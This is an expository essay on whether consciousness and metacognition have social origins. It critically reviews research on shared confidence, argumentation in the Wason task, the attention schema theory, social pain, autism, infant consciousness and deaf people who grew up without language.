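System 2 metacognition is slower, uses working memory and produces thoughts such as "I'm not sure." Shea and colleagues think only humans are likely to have it. One person's brain has no direct access to the automatic signals in another's, so people working together need to put those signals in a form they can share. If two people are chasing a rabbit, one can tell the other how clearly he sees it, so they can decide whose lead to follow. Rushby makes a similar argument about goals.

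Shea and colleagues distinguish several versions of their claim. The most modest is that people use system 2 metacognition to coordinate, which Bahrami and colleagues' results support. A bolder version is that this metacognition evolved for coordination, and that people came to use it by themselves only as a side effect. The most radical is that slow, deliberate thinking as a whole evolved for sharing metacognitive information. Shea and colleagues explicitly decline to speculate about how these claims relate to the emergence of consciousness.

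They also suggest a test. In an unfamiliar joint task, stopping people from talking about their confidence should do more harm than stopping them from talking about the task itself. Bahrami and colleagues' no-talking condition did not test this, because it prevented both.

Even if the prediction is correct, Rushby's theory still has the problem that the social use of explicit confidence need not have come first. Explicit confidence also helps a person working alone, such as a student deciding what to study again.

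### Learning to be unsure

Four of the six researchers who proposed the two-system account later argued that explicit metacognition is largely learned from other people. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) compare it to reading, a skill that teaching can build from brain mechanisms that evolved for recognising small objects. If they are right, explicit metacognition builds on inherited abilities but is mainly a cultural product rather than a genetic adaptation.

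In their view, children have to learn to distinguish uncertainty from other feelings. Being afraid of a bear, for example, is different from being unsure whether you saw one. Games such as peek-a-boo may help, because the child is alternately sure and unsure where the adult's face is, and hears different words in each state.

People also learn what these feelings mean. They tend to believe statements that are easy to read, but experimenters have reversed this by making the true statements hard to read and the false ones easy. Finally, people learn how to express confidence. If "sure" means a 95% chance to one partner and 70% to the other, they will misjudge each other's confidence.

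This evidence shows that experience and teaching can change how people interpret their confidence, but not that people get the whole ability from others. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. However, a person can be more confident about everything without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparison of this skill across cultures. They also concede that there is less evidence for cultural selection, in which better ways of monitoring one's thoughts spread because more people learn them.

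Some of their evidence now looks weaker. They cited *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), in which people received feedback over eight sessions on how well their confidence matched their performance at a visual task. Participants' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, even in a separate memory task. But Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, found that the first session had offered no reward and that the rewards did not match the instructions for using the confidence scale. When they corrected both problems in a new experiment, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect.

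Newer studies are more encouraging. *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old’s Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* (2025) reports that feedback helped children, but describes earlier findings as sparse and mixed. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) reports that training helped people decide when to set reminders. Some participants learned whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, so they may have corrected their general level of confidence without getting better at recognising particular mistakes.

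Even a complete failure to train adults would not refute Heyes and colleagues, because what children learn from other people can be hard to change in adulthood, as accents often are. A better test would be whether parents' talk about being sure or unsure affects how children's metacognition develops. Heyes and colleagues expect that it does, because children's mindreading varies with how much their mothers talk about mental states, and studies of deaf people also link language to mindreading.

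This developmental claim is about explicit metacognition, not experience. Heyes and colleagues define explicit metacognition as working with conscious representations, so a child who learns it must already be conscious. For example, a baby playing peek-a-boo sees the face before she learns to say she is sure it is there.

### Four cards and an argument

People find it hard to explain why one faint patch looked brighter than another, so partners in that task had little to share except their confidence. People working on a logic problem can also share reasons. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), someone who knows the answer to such a problem can sometimes persuade others without sounding very confident.

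In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments. People get useful information from others, but would be easy to deceive if they believed everything they heard. An argument lets a listener check a claim without trusting the speaker.

The theory predicts that people will look mainly for reasons that support what they already think, because they need those reasons to persuade others. It also predicts that people will reason better in discussions with someone who disagrees. Mercier and Sperber's main example of this is the Wason selection task.

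Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. You have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is E and 7, though many people choose E and 4. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

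Only about 10% of people working alone solve this problem, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups have reached 80%. If each person has a 10% chance of solving it, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one solver (1 − 0.9⁵). So groups that reached 80% must have done more than pass on a solution that one member already had.

The groups also seem to have done more than follow their cleverest member. Transcripts show that most people changed their answers only after someone had convinced them they were wrong. It is also unlikely that the groups simply tried harder, because paying individuals for correct answers does not generally improve their performance.

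A much larger study found a smaller benefit. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) reports 500 online conversations in small groups, most of them made up of paid crowd workers. The share of individual answers that were right rose from 11% before discussion to 33% afterwards. In the 18 groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%.

In 44% of the groups that ended with the right answer, nobody had been right at the start, so discussion must have helped some groups discover it. Three people with an 11% chance each would have about a 30% chance of including a solver. The overall result was close to that even though some groups succeeded without an initial solver, so in other groups a member who already had the answer probably failed to persuade everyone.

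Agreement was also a poor sign that a group was right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the conversations and found that everyone agreed on the right answer in 11% of groups and on a wrong answer in 13%. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, which may help explain why these groups did worse than those in the laboratory.

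The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion tends to help when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is. Groups that already agree can just give one another more reasons for the same opinion. People seem to expect too little of discussion. In six studies by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, even psychologists who study reasoning underestimated how much it helps with the Wason task.

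These results show that argument can improve reasoning, but reasoning could still have evolved to help individuals, because other people would catch some of an individual's mistakes either way. The bias towards one's own opinion is better evidence that reasoning evolved for argument, since it helps someone trying to win an argument more than someone trying to find the truth alone. But Mercier and Sperber point out that people sometimes fail to look for opposing evidence because they have no reason to doubt what they believe. Someone who remembers putting her keys in her pocket will look there first, whether or not she expects an argument.

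### Children, chimpanzees and joint goals

People who argue about the best answer must usually already want to solve the problem together. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the ability to share goals, which he calls shared intentionality, made human thinking different from that of other apes. When two people have a joint goal, each wants to achieve it with the other, and each knows that the other wants this too.

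Tomasello argues that early humans came to depend on finding food together. People who hunted with a partner had to consider how the partner saw the situation and would judge their contribution. Larger groups later developed shared customs and standards, and people learned to judge their own reasoning by them. In this account, shared goals came before the kind of argument that interests Mercier and Sperber.

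In a 2006 experiment, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees. Each child or chimpanzee played games and solved problems with an adult human, who stopped taking part at a set point. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to join in again, but none of the chimpanzees did. The children seemed to treat the activity as a joint one.

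The study tested only three chimpanzees, and unlike the children, they had to cooperate with a member of another species. They may also have cared less about these particular games. But even if only humans form joint goals, a chimpanzee that doesn't invite a partner back to a game can still enjoy the game or feel pain, so joint goals would explain a difference in how humans cooperate and think rather than why they have experiences.

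### Sharing a judgement and having an experience

These experiments give good evidence that groups can benefit when members report their confidence and give reasons. But they varied what people could tell each other, not whether people had experiences. In Bahrami and colleagues' silent condition, participants presumably saw the patches as vividly and felt as sure or unsure as before, but they lost the benefit because they could no longer discuss what they had seen.

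Like Bidner and Francois's model, the formula would give the same results without experience. For example, two light meters with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 could reach 1.27 together. To show that experience contributes something more, an experimenter would need to compare people who had experienced the information with people who hadn't but could report it equally well. Blindsight patients don't provide this comparison because, as Block argued, they seem to lack normal access to the information as well as experience of it.

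Human confidence may still depend on experience. Someone who says she is barely sure is usually describing how things seem to her, and that feeling may help to produce her words. If so, experience plays a part in human cooperation today, but it could have evolved long before it took on that role. Frith and Metzinger's argument about regret has the same problem.

Another problem is that explicit metacognition and the exchange of reasons both seem limited to humans. If rats and octopuses feel pain, experience is much older than these abilities and cannot have first spread because of them.

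## Brain evidence on awareness and social perception

Noticing that a kettle is steaming requires neither language nor another person, but Michael Graziano thinks even this simple awareness is connected with social life, because people model their own awareness in much the same way as they model other people's. If he is right, brain studies should find some overlap between these two processes.

### A model of attention

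Graziano's attention schema theory starts with attention, which is a physical process. The brain receives more signals than it can process fully, so they compete, and the winners grow stronger and have more influence on what a person does and remembers. Engineers find a complicated system easier to control if they have a simplified model of it. The brain has such a model of the body, called the body schema, which tracks where an arm is but contains nothing about bones or tendons. Graziano proposes that the brain also has a model of its own attention, the attention schema.

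Suppose the cook is attending to the kettle. Her attention schema represents her attention as a sort of mental grip on the kettle, located somewhere inside her, that lets her react to the kettle and remember it. This is why she says she is aware of the kettle. The schema contains nothing about neurons or competing signals, so if someone asks what her awareness is made of, she has no answer and may conclude that it isn't physical.

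Her husband sees her looking at the kettle and models her attention in a similar way, so he perceives her as aware of the kettle and expects her to reach for it. Such models can be useful without being accurate. In 2019, Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and their colleagues asked people how far a paper tube could tilt before it fell over. When a face was looking at the tube, people answered as if its gaze gently pushed the tube, though few believed anything comes out of the eyes.

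Graziano and Webb (2017), in *From Sponge to Human*, compare awareness to the colour white. People see white as pure brightness even after learning that white light is a mixture of colours. Similarly, Graziano and Webb argue, people will go on believing in a non-physical inner experience even though it does not exist. This may explain why people say that experience is mysterious, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that the pain of a burn itself needs explaining. Graziano and Kastner (2011), in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, admitted that an early version of the theory did not fully explain experience.

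*Illusionism Big and Small* classes the attention schema theory as a higher-order theory, like the one Everett defends. But the brain builds its model of attention automatically, without deliberate thought about thinking, so the theory is compatible with a dog feeling pain.

### Other people's attention or one's own

Graziano has changed his emphasis. In 2011, he and Kastner proposed that awareness is social perception applied to oneself. They thought the main purpose of the brain's social machinery was to predict what other people would do. They made no firm claim about whether its use on others or on oneself evolved first, but presumed that the two evolved together.

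Three years later, in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness*, Graziano proposed that animals first used a model of attention to control their own. In this account, nervous systems began to strengthen some signals at the expense of others about half a billion years ago. Animals then gained more deliberate control of their attention, and with it a model of attention. They began to use the model on one another only later. Graziano suggested that this social use might have expanded greatly with the first primates, about 65 million years ago, or might be much older. By 2017 he and Webb were considering a date of at least 350 million years ago, which assumes that primates, dogs and crows all inherited the ability from a common ancestor. They point out that even a zebra would benefit from knowing whether a lion has noticed it.

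This change affects the claim about the origin of awareness, because if awareness first helped animals control their own attention, it would have been useful to an animal living alone. Its social use would have come later, as an exaptation. The 2011 version allows that awareness could have had a social benefit from the start.

The later version makes a prediction that doesn't involve other people. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) argue that people should be able to attend to something without being aware of it, but should control their attention less well when they are unaware of it. In an experiment Webb and his colleagues reported that year, a dot appeared on one side of a screen, followed by a pair of rings. The dot was invisible if the rings came 50 milliseconds after it and visible if they came after 100. A target then appeared on one side, and people responded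 faster if the dot had drawn their attention to that side.

When people saw the dot, their attention to its location faded gradually. When they didn't see it, their attention was stronger at 270 milliseconds than when they did, but weaker at 590 milliseconds. This fits the prediction that attention is less stable without awareness. However, the timing of the rings also differed between the two conditions, and this could itself have affected attention.

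Child development also seems to suggest that awareness of oneself comes before awareness of others. In a commentary on Graziano and Kastner's paper, Michiel van Elk and Olaf Blanke noted that babies become aware of their own bodies within a few months, while mindreading emerges gradually from the fourth year. But the mindreading tests they had in mind are hard, and a baby might perceive that her mother is looking at a toy long before she can work out what her mother believes about it.

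### Kevin and the temporoparietal junction

Most of the brain evidence for a social link involves the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind each ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This area often becomes active when people think about what someone else believes. Costa, Torriero and colleagues (2008), in *Prefrontal and Temporo-Parietal Involvement in Taking Others’ Perspective*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt it in 11 people. Pulses to the right temporoparietal junction, and to part of the right frontal lobe, interfered with their understanding of stories about false beliefs.

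Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014), in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, tested whether the same spot matters for a person's own awareness. First, 50 people in a brain scanner looked at a cartoon man called Kevin beside an object, such as a cupcake or a burning house, and rated how aware he was of it. Kevin looked either towards the object or away, and his expression either suited it or didn't. When both cues suggested he was aware, people gave the highest rating 81% of the time. When the cues conflicted, they most often gave the middle rating. The temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain was more active in trials where people seemed to find the cues conflicting.

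One to eight weeks later, 18 of these people came back and tried to detect a faint dot on the left or right of a screen while a magnetic pulse disrupted part of the junction.

| Where the pulse went | People tested | Effect on seeing the dot |
|---|---|---|
| The spot most active when that person judged Kevin | 13 | Relatively worse on the side opposite the pulse (p = 0.03) |
| A spot 2 cm further forward | 14 | No significant effect (p = 0.75) |

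The design is clever because it tests both abilities at the same place in the same person. But the groups were small, and Kelly and colleagues tested each spot separately. A significant effect at one spot and none at the other does not establish that the two spots differ. In the scanning result, the area may have been responding to the difficulty of the decision rather than to Kevin's awareness specifically, since people took about 1.7 seconds to answer when the cues conflicted and 1.4 when they agreed.

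In a later study, *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) used stories instead of faces. They pointed out that people must track more than gaze, since they can tell over the phone whether someone is listening. In the study, 32 people read short stories in a scanner. In one version, Kevin walks into his closet and notices a bright red tie, and in another he looks for it. Other versions replaced Kevin with "you". The researchers then tested whether a computer program could use patterns of brain activity to distinguish stories in which something caught the character's attention from those in which the character directed it.

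With data from the left temporoparietal junction, the program was right 52.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It was right 51.9% of the time when it was trained on stories about "you" and tested on stories about someone else, or the reverse. Guterstam and colleagues take this second result as a sign that people represent their own attention and other people's in partly the same way. They had predicted that the area would represent the two differently, and ran the second test only after finding no difference.

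Both effects are tiny, though unlikely to be due to chance. They may also reflect how the brain processes the meanings of phrases like "notices" and "looks for", which are the same whoever the story is about. The right junction, which appears most often in research on awareness and belief, showed no significant effect.

### Losing half the world

People with damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, sometimes stop noticing anything on the opposite side, a condition called spatial neglect. Patients with right-sided damage may miss people, sounds and touches on the left, and seem to have forgotten that the left exists. Graziano and Kastner thought this was arguably the best evidence for their theory. If social machinery in the right temporoparietal junction produces awareness, damage there should remove it, and severe neglect often follows damage in or near that region.

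Other researchers trace neglect mainly to damage higher up, in an area involved in directing attention. Graziano and Kastner suggest that both views are right and that there are two kinds of neglect. Some patients would have trouble directing their attention, while others would have lost their model of it.

In another commentary on the paper, Peter Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto argued that losing the model should not cause neglect. If attention still works, information about things on the left should still guide what a patient says and does. She should be able to cross out every line on a page, for example, which many patients with neglect fail to do. She should instead lose the ability to distinguish how things are from how they seem to her. Carruthers and Picciuto therefore think the damage affects attention itself, in an area that happens to be close to the social one.

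Graziano and Kastner replied that Carruthers and Picciuto treat awareness as an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. Graziano and Kastner think awareness and attention strengthen each other, so losing one severely impairs the other. But Carruthers and Picciuto do give awareness an effect, since it lets people say how things seem. The dispute is about how far attention depends on awareness, and in the experiment with the dot and the rings, people could still attend to a dot they didn't see.

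Graziano and Kastner also proposed a better test. A patient who neglects the left side of space should find it hard to tell when someone else is paying attention to something there. Experimenters would still need to rule out that the patient had failed to see what the other person was looking at.

### Neighbours in the brain

The examples of neglect, Kevin and the red tie all raise the same problem. A scanner shows activity in patches of tissue containing huge numbers of neurons, so two abilities can appear to share an area when they only use neighbouring ones. One study that Graziano and Kastner discuss found that shifting attention and thinking about beliefs activated overlapping parts of the junction, but the activity peaked in different places. They answer that neighbouring parts of the brain tend to do related things. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that the same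 part does both.

*Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes a meta-analysis with mixed results. The front part of the right temporoparietal junction seems to be involved in both redirecting attention and mindreading, and the back part only in mindreading. The overlap in the front may be real, but it could come from something more general that both abilities need.

When something appears in an unexpected place, a person has to move her attention there and also revise her expectations. Parisi, Mazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Updating in Attentional Orienting Relies on the Right Temporoparietal Junction*, used magnetic pulses to separate these two steps, and linked the right temporoparietal junction to revising expectations. People may also need to revise their expectations when they see Kevin smile at a cupcake but look away from it, or when a character in a story turns out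 to have a false belief. If so, the area could contribute to both social and non-social tasks without awareness being a form of social perception.

Some evidence links the right temporoparietal junction to awareness more directly. Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues (2021), in *Attention, awareness, and the right temporoparietal junction*, found this area active when awareness of a cue helped people control their attention, but not measurably active in a comparison task. An earlier study by Webb and colleagues had linked the area to awareness even in a design meant to hold attention constant. Morales and colleagues questioned whether attention really was constant, and Graziano responded in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*. *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* offers a simpler explanation of such links, in which the brain's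 attention networks help determine which sights people can report.

None of these studies needed a second person, so they add little to the case that awareness has a social basis. They are relevant to Graziano's later claim that awareness helps people control their own attention.

### Learning to be conscious

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues gave social life a larger role in *Learning to be conscious* (2020). They argue that a brain becomes conscious by learning to represent its own activity. Rahimian (2021), in *Consciousness in Solitude*, quotes the three conditions on which they think experience depends:

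- enough processing power to simulate some of the brain's own workings;
- continuous learning that tries to predict what will happen next;
- a rich social environment from which an individual can build models of itself.

Cleeremans and colleagues include the third because people cannot observe other people's minds. To predict what her mother will do, a child has to imagine unseen states in somebody much like herself. The researchers think this helps to produce experience.

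Rahimian objects that a solitary animal would also benefit from modelling itself. A model of its body would help it move, and a model of its attention would help it decide what to concentrate on. If its descendants began to live in groups, they could use these models to understand one another. This would explain any overlap between self-perception and social perception without implying that either requires living in a group. It would also explain mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched.

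This is a good argument against the idea that experience could have evolved only in social animals. It is weaker against the claim that each individual needs company to become conscious, because an ability that helps an animal when it is alone may still develop only in company. In many songbird species, for example, a male can sing by himself but has to hear adults first when he is young.

Rahimian also asks whether a creature without social models would have no experience at all or only a simpler kind. Cleeremans and colleagues say it is an open question which organisms meet their conditions, and they argued in a later reply that at least a moderate version of their account allows for conscious animals. Their disagreement with Rahimian mostly disappears if the social condition applies only to the sophisticated experience of adult humans. If it applies to all experience, then a newborn baby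 presumably feels nothing when a nurse pricks her heel, because she has had almost no chance to learn from other people. That claim would need stronger evidence than an overlap between brain areas in adults.

### Rejection and burns

In 2003 Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Kipling Williams scanned the brains of 13 people as they were rejected in a computer game. Each person played catch with two simulated players, who at some point stopped throwing them the ball. Activity then rose in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area that is also active during bodily pain. It rose most in those who felt most distressed.

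The same area also responds to surprises, conflicts and mental effort, so its activity is poor evidence that someone is in pain. In 2021 Laetitia Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Nathan Spreng combined 53 studies that used the ball game and found that exclusion did not reliably activate this area.

Stronger rejection produced a more convincing overlap with physical pain. In 2011 Ethan Kross and his colleagues studied 40 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. Looking at a photograph of the former partner activated some of the same brain areas as painful heat on the arm, including areas that process bodily sensations. But in 2014 Choong-Wan Woo, Tor Wager and their colleagues examined detailed patterns of activity in about 60 people. They found one pattern that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth and another that distinguished the former partner from a friend. Neither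 pattern worked well for the other distinction, even within the areas that both experiences activated.

In a 2010 study, Nathan DeWall and his colleagues gave 62 people either the painkiller paracetamol or a placebo every day for three weeks. Those who took paracetamol reported fewer hurt feelings as the weeks went by. This could mean the drug acts on something that rejection and injury share. But Geoffrey Durso and his colleagues reported in 2015 that paracetamol also made pleasant pictures seem less pleasant, so it may dull emotional reactions in general.

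Rejection and bodily pain can both feel bad even if the brain produces them differently. But we can't tell from the studies which kind of pain came first, because a shared system would fit either order. Andrews and Miller cite the close connections between social and emotional circuits as support for their view that feeling began with social life, while Eisenberger and Lieberman think that social pain came to use an older system for bodily pain.

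### Autism and awareness

If awareness depends on the brain systems for perceiving other minds, people who find it harder to read others might be less aware of everything, including colours and the pain of a burn. Studies of autistic people could test this, because many autistic people do worse than average on some mindreading tasks. But the tasks may exaggerate the difference. The sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other.

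Rogier Kievit and Hilde Geurts reviewed some of the evidence from autism in a commentary on Graziano and Kastner's paper. About half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, or difficulty recognising their own emotions, compared with about a tenth of the general population. In one study, autistic children had normal bodily reactions to emotional events but differed from other children in the feelings they reported. This fits the idea that people use the same abilities to understand themselves and others. But Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues found that, after accounting for alexithymia, autistic people's empathic responses were no different from other people's. So alexithymia may explain these differences better than autism does.

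These studies are about self-knowledge, or how well people recognise and describe their emotions, so they are not evidence that autistic people experience less. Many autistic people find ordinary sounds, lights and fabrics overwhelming, which would be surprising if their awareness were faint. Others react unusually little to pain or heat, but this would support a social theory only if researchers showed that the people with the weakest sensations also have the most trouble perceiving other minds.

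Graziano and Kastner give two responses that are hard to reconcile. They welcome the evidence on emotions as a sign that autistic people have a deficit in consciousness. But they also say their theory does not predict that every difficulty in social perception reduces awareness, because it ties awareness only to the ability to model attention. The second response is more plausible, since someone can see that a friend is looking at the clock without realizing that the friend wants to leave.

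Autism is therefore good evidence against any theory that says experience requires skilled mindreading, but not against the attention schema theory. Evidence against that theory would be someone who had no model of attention, their own or anyone else's, but still consciously saw things and felt pain.

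## People and animals without language or company

If children learn to be conscious from other people, or by learning to talk, then someone who grew up without company or language should lack consciousness, or at least part of it. Raising a baby alone to test this would be unethical, so the evidence about people comes from infancy, deafness, neglect and strokes. People usually have both language and company, so the most useful cases are those in which someone had only one.

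### Before the first word

A newborn baby has no language and has hardly met anyone, but she can't tell us whether she feels anything. *Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) describes two views. On the late-onset view, consciousness needs cognitive abilities that are unlikely to appear before a child's first birthday. On the early-onset view, consciousness is probably present at birth or shortly afterwards, and may begin in the last three months of pregnancy.

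Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, look in babies for signs that go with consciousness in adults. They don't trust any one sign on its own, so they ask whether several appear at around the same age.

| Sign | Link with consciousness in adults | Youngest age with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's resting network and its attention network affect each other | A similar pattern returns as people recover from anaesthesia or severe brain damage | Birth |
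| A late brain response when a familiar pattern of sounds changes | Generally occurs only in conscious people | Birth |
| Holding back a glance at a flash because something better will appear elsewhere | Involves deliberate control of attention | 4 months |
| Hearing "da" when a voice says "ba" and the lips say "ga" | Disappears if people don't consciously see the lips | 5 months |
| Missing the second of two things that appear in quick succession | The first keeps the second out of awareness | 5 months |

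In the test with sounds, a baby hears three low beeps and a high one, over and over. Then she hears four low beeps, which break the pattern even though they are all alike. Her brain can respond with surprise only if it has kept track of the pattern across many groups of beeps.

Frohlich and Bayne conclude that babies are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier. This is good evidence that consciousness doesn't need language, since no five-month-old can talk. It is much weaker evidence that consciousness doesn't need company, because people have fed, held and smiled at a five-month-old all her life. Only signs of consciousness at birth could show that it doesn't need company, and these are less convincing. Frohlich and Bayne note that researchers have yet to find the behavioural signs in newborns, and a brain network could be in place before it works as it does in an adult.

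*Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* reports that newborns distinguish their own cry from another baby's within a day of birth, and their mother's voice from a stranger's within about three days. But a brain can distinguish sounds without conscious hearing, much as people with blindsight can guess what is in front of them without consciously seeing it.

Pain would be the most important case, but Frohlich and Bayne set it aside. They know of no well-confirmed way to tell pain from nociception in a young infant. As recently as the 1980s, some surgeons operated on babies without anaesthesia. Few would defend this now, but the practice changed more out of caution than because a decisive experiment had settled the question.

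*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) collected 247 replies from people at two conferences, about a fifth of those registered. Of the respondents, 75% thought newborns are conscious and 9% thought they are not, while 49% said self-consciousness first develops at around six months or later. So the usual view is that a baby can feel a heel prick long before she can think of herself as the one who feels it. Although this is only a poll, it shows that few specialists would accept that all experience has to be learned from others.

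### Joseph, Ildefonso and Helen Keller

Unlike newborns, deaf people who grow up without a shared language have had years of company. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. If there is no school or deaf community nearby, they can reach adulthood without learning any language, though many invent gestures, called home sign, to use with their families. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010) suggests that such people may be less rare than we tend to think.

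The neurologist Oliver Sacks described one of them, an 11-year-old called Joseph, in *Seeing Voices* (1989). Joseph had just started at a school for the deaf and had no language. He could sort objects and solve visual puzzles, and he plainly longed to communicate. But he couldn't tell anyone what he had done at the weekend, or even grasp that someone was asking him. Sacks thought Joseph had no clear sense of the past and lived almost entirely in the present.

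Sacks did not doubt that Joseph saw things and had feelings. Joseph seemed to lack something more like autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of oneself as existing through time. But when a boy has no language, it is hard to tell whether he doesn't remember his weekend or just can't say that he does.

Another case makes Sacks's conclusion look doubtful. In the late 1970s, Susan Schaller, a sign-language interpreter, met a deaf man of 27, whom she later called Ildefonso, in a Los Angeles classroom. As she tells it in Radiolab's *Words* (2010), he copied every sign she made because he didn't know that signs stood for things. She gave up teaching him directly and instead taught an imaginary pupil in an empty chair while he watched. After many days, he realized that everything has a name and slapped the table. He demanded the signs for the table, the door and the clock, then burst into tears.

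Some years later, Ildefonso took Schaller to meet a group of deaf friends who had no language either. One of them acted out a bullfight, playing the bull, the matador and a spectator. Then another man acted out the same bullfight and added a detail, such as somebody's hat. Schaller estimates that they took 45 minutes to say roughly "Do you remember the woman at the bullfight?" If she understood them correctly, these men could recall the past and share their memories without a language, though very slowly. Their miming could be called a primitive language, but it was not the kind that Joseph lacked and his classmates had.

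Schaller asked Ildefonso many times what his life had been like before he could sign. He called it a dark time and didn't want to talk about it. Beyond that, he told her only that he couldn't remember and that he thought differently now.

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, and her teacher arrived when she was six. Keller's *The Story of My Life* (1903) describes a child with an active mind in the years between. She asked for bread by pretending to slice and butter it, and for ice cream by pretending to turn the freezer and shivering. She locked her mother in the pantry and sat outside laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. When she set fire to her apron and burned her hands, she made a noise that brought her nurse running. She also knew that other people talked with their mouths and that she didn't, which made her furious.

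Five years later, Keller gave a much bleaker account of the same period. She wrote that she had no will or intellect and did not know she existed. She said consciousness first existed for her when she learned what "I" and "me" meant.

People often cite this as proof that language creates consciousness. But Keller also recalled experiences such as anger, satisfaction, the discomfort of getting wet, and the taste of ice cream on her tongue when she wanted some. If "consciousness" means thinking about herself, the passage makes sense, but it supports only a claim about self-consciousness. Even that claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier book, because a child who is angry that she can't talk as others do has some idea of herself. Keller had also heard speech for 19 months and had begun to say a few words, so she was never entirely without language.

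All of these accounts are weakened by the fact that people could give them only after learning a language. Someone who remembers nothing from before then may have had no experiences, or may have had them and forgotten them. Most adults remember nothing from before the age of two or three, but few conclude that toddlers feel nothing. People who do remember the time before they had language must describe it in words and ideas they acquired later. Keller herself warned that "the woman paints the child's experiences in her own fantasy."

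### Where will Sally look?

Controlled experiments avoid this problem because they test what people can do, not what they remember. Most have concerned mindreading. In the standard false-belief task, a doll called Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Sally didn't see Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the place where Sally left it. Many hearing children get this right between the ages of four and five.

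Many deaf children don't pass the task until much later. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) describes a study in which Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of it to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both. The two children who had grown up with deaf, signing parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal ran a larger study to test whether early conversation had helped them.

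This time the children did three tasks. Late signers, whose families could hear, passed an average of 1.44 at an average age of nine. Native signers, who had used sign language at home with a deaf relative, passed 2.73, and hearing children aged four and a half passed 2.52. Deafness therefore did not cause the delay. Low intelligence and poor language at the time of the test apparently did not cause it either, because the native and late signers did not differ significantly in either.

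Children may also need to keep having such conversations. In a study of deaf pupils in Estonia and Sweden, native signers at schools that used sign language scored 6.59 out of 8 on mindreading tasks, about the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that relied on speech and lip-reading scored 4.46, about the same as late signers. The pupils were not assigned to schools at random, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

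In the late 1970s, a school in Nicaragua brought together about 50 deaf children who had no shared language. The teachers taught in Spanish, but the children turned their separate gestures into a common sign language on the bus and in the playground. Younger pupils learned it from them and made it richer. Ann Senghas, who studied the school for 20 years, told Radiolab that the first signers had only a sign or two for thinking and knowing, while the younger ones had 10 or 12.

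She and Jennie Pyers showed both groups a comic strip in which a boy hides his train under a bed and his little brother moves it to a toy box. Seven of the eight older signers, some in their thirties, said the boy would look in the toy box. All of the younger signers correctly said he would look under the bed. Over the next two years, younger signers began to visit the social club where the older ones met. Some of the older signers learned the new signs for thinking, and some of those who did then passed the test.

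In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language drives the development of a mature theory of mind, beyond the effect of social experience. The timing of the older signers' improvement fits this conclusion, but they gained new companions and new topics of conversation along with the new signs, so the study can't show that the signs themselves caused the improvement.

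Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four Nicaraguan adults, three men and one woman, who had only home sign. They had led fairly normal social lives with hearing relatives and neighbours. To avoid relying on language, Gagne and Coppola first let every participant experience a false belief. In one task, participants chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies, and then discovered that the four were fake. In another, they matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, and then found that it contained a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and the participants earned money for predicting what he would choose.

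| Group | Shared language | Average schooling | Passed with cookies | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | None | 6 months | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First Nicaraguan signers | A new sign language, from age 2 to 5 | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing people with little schooling | Spanish, from birth | 5 months | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real cookies, or pair the matchbox with a lock, as if he knew what they knew. Yet they could tell what someone sitting opposite could see and how an object looked from another side. They also understood that a photograph can show how things were before they changed.

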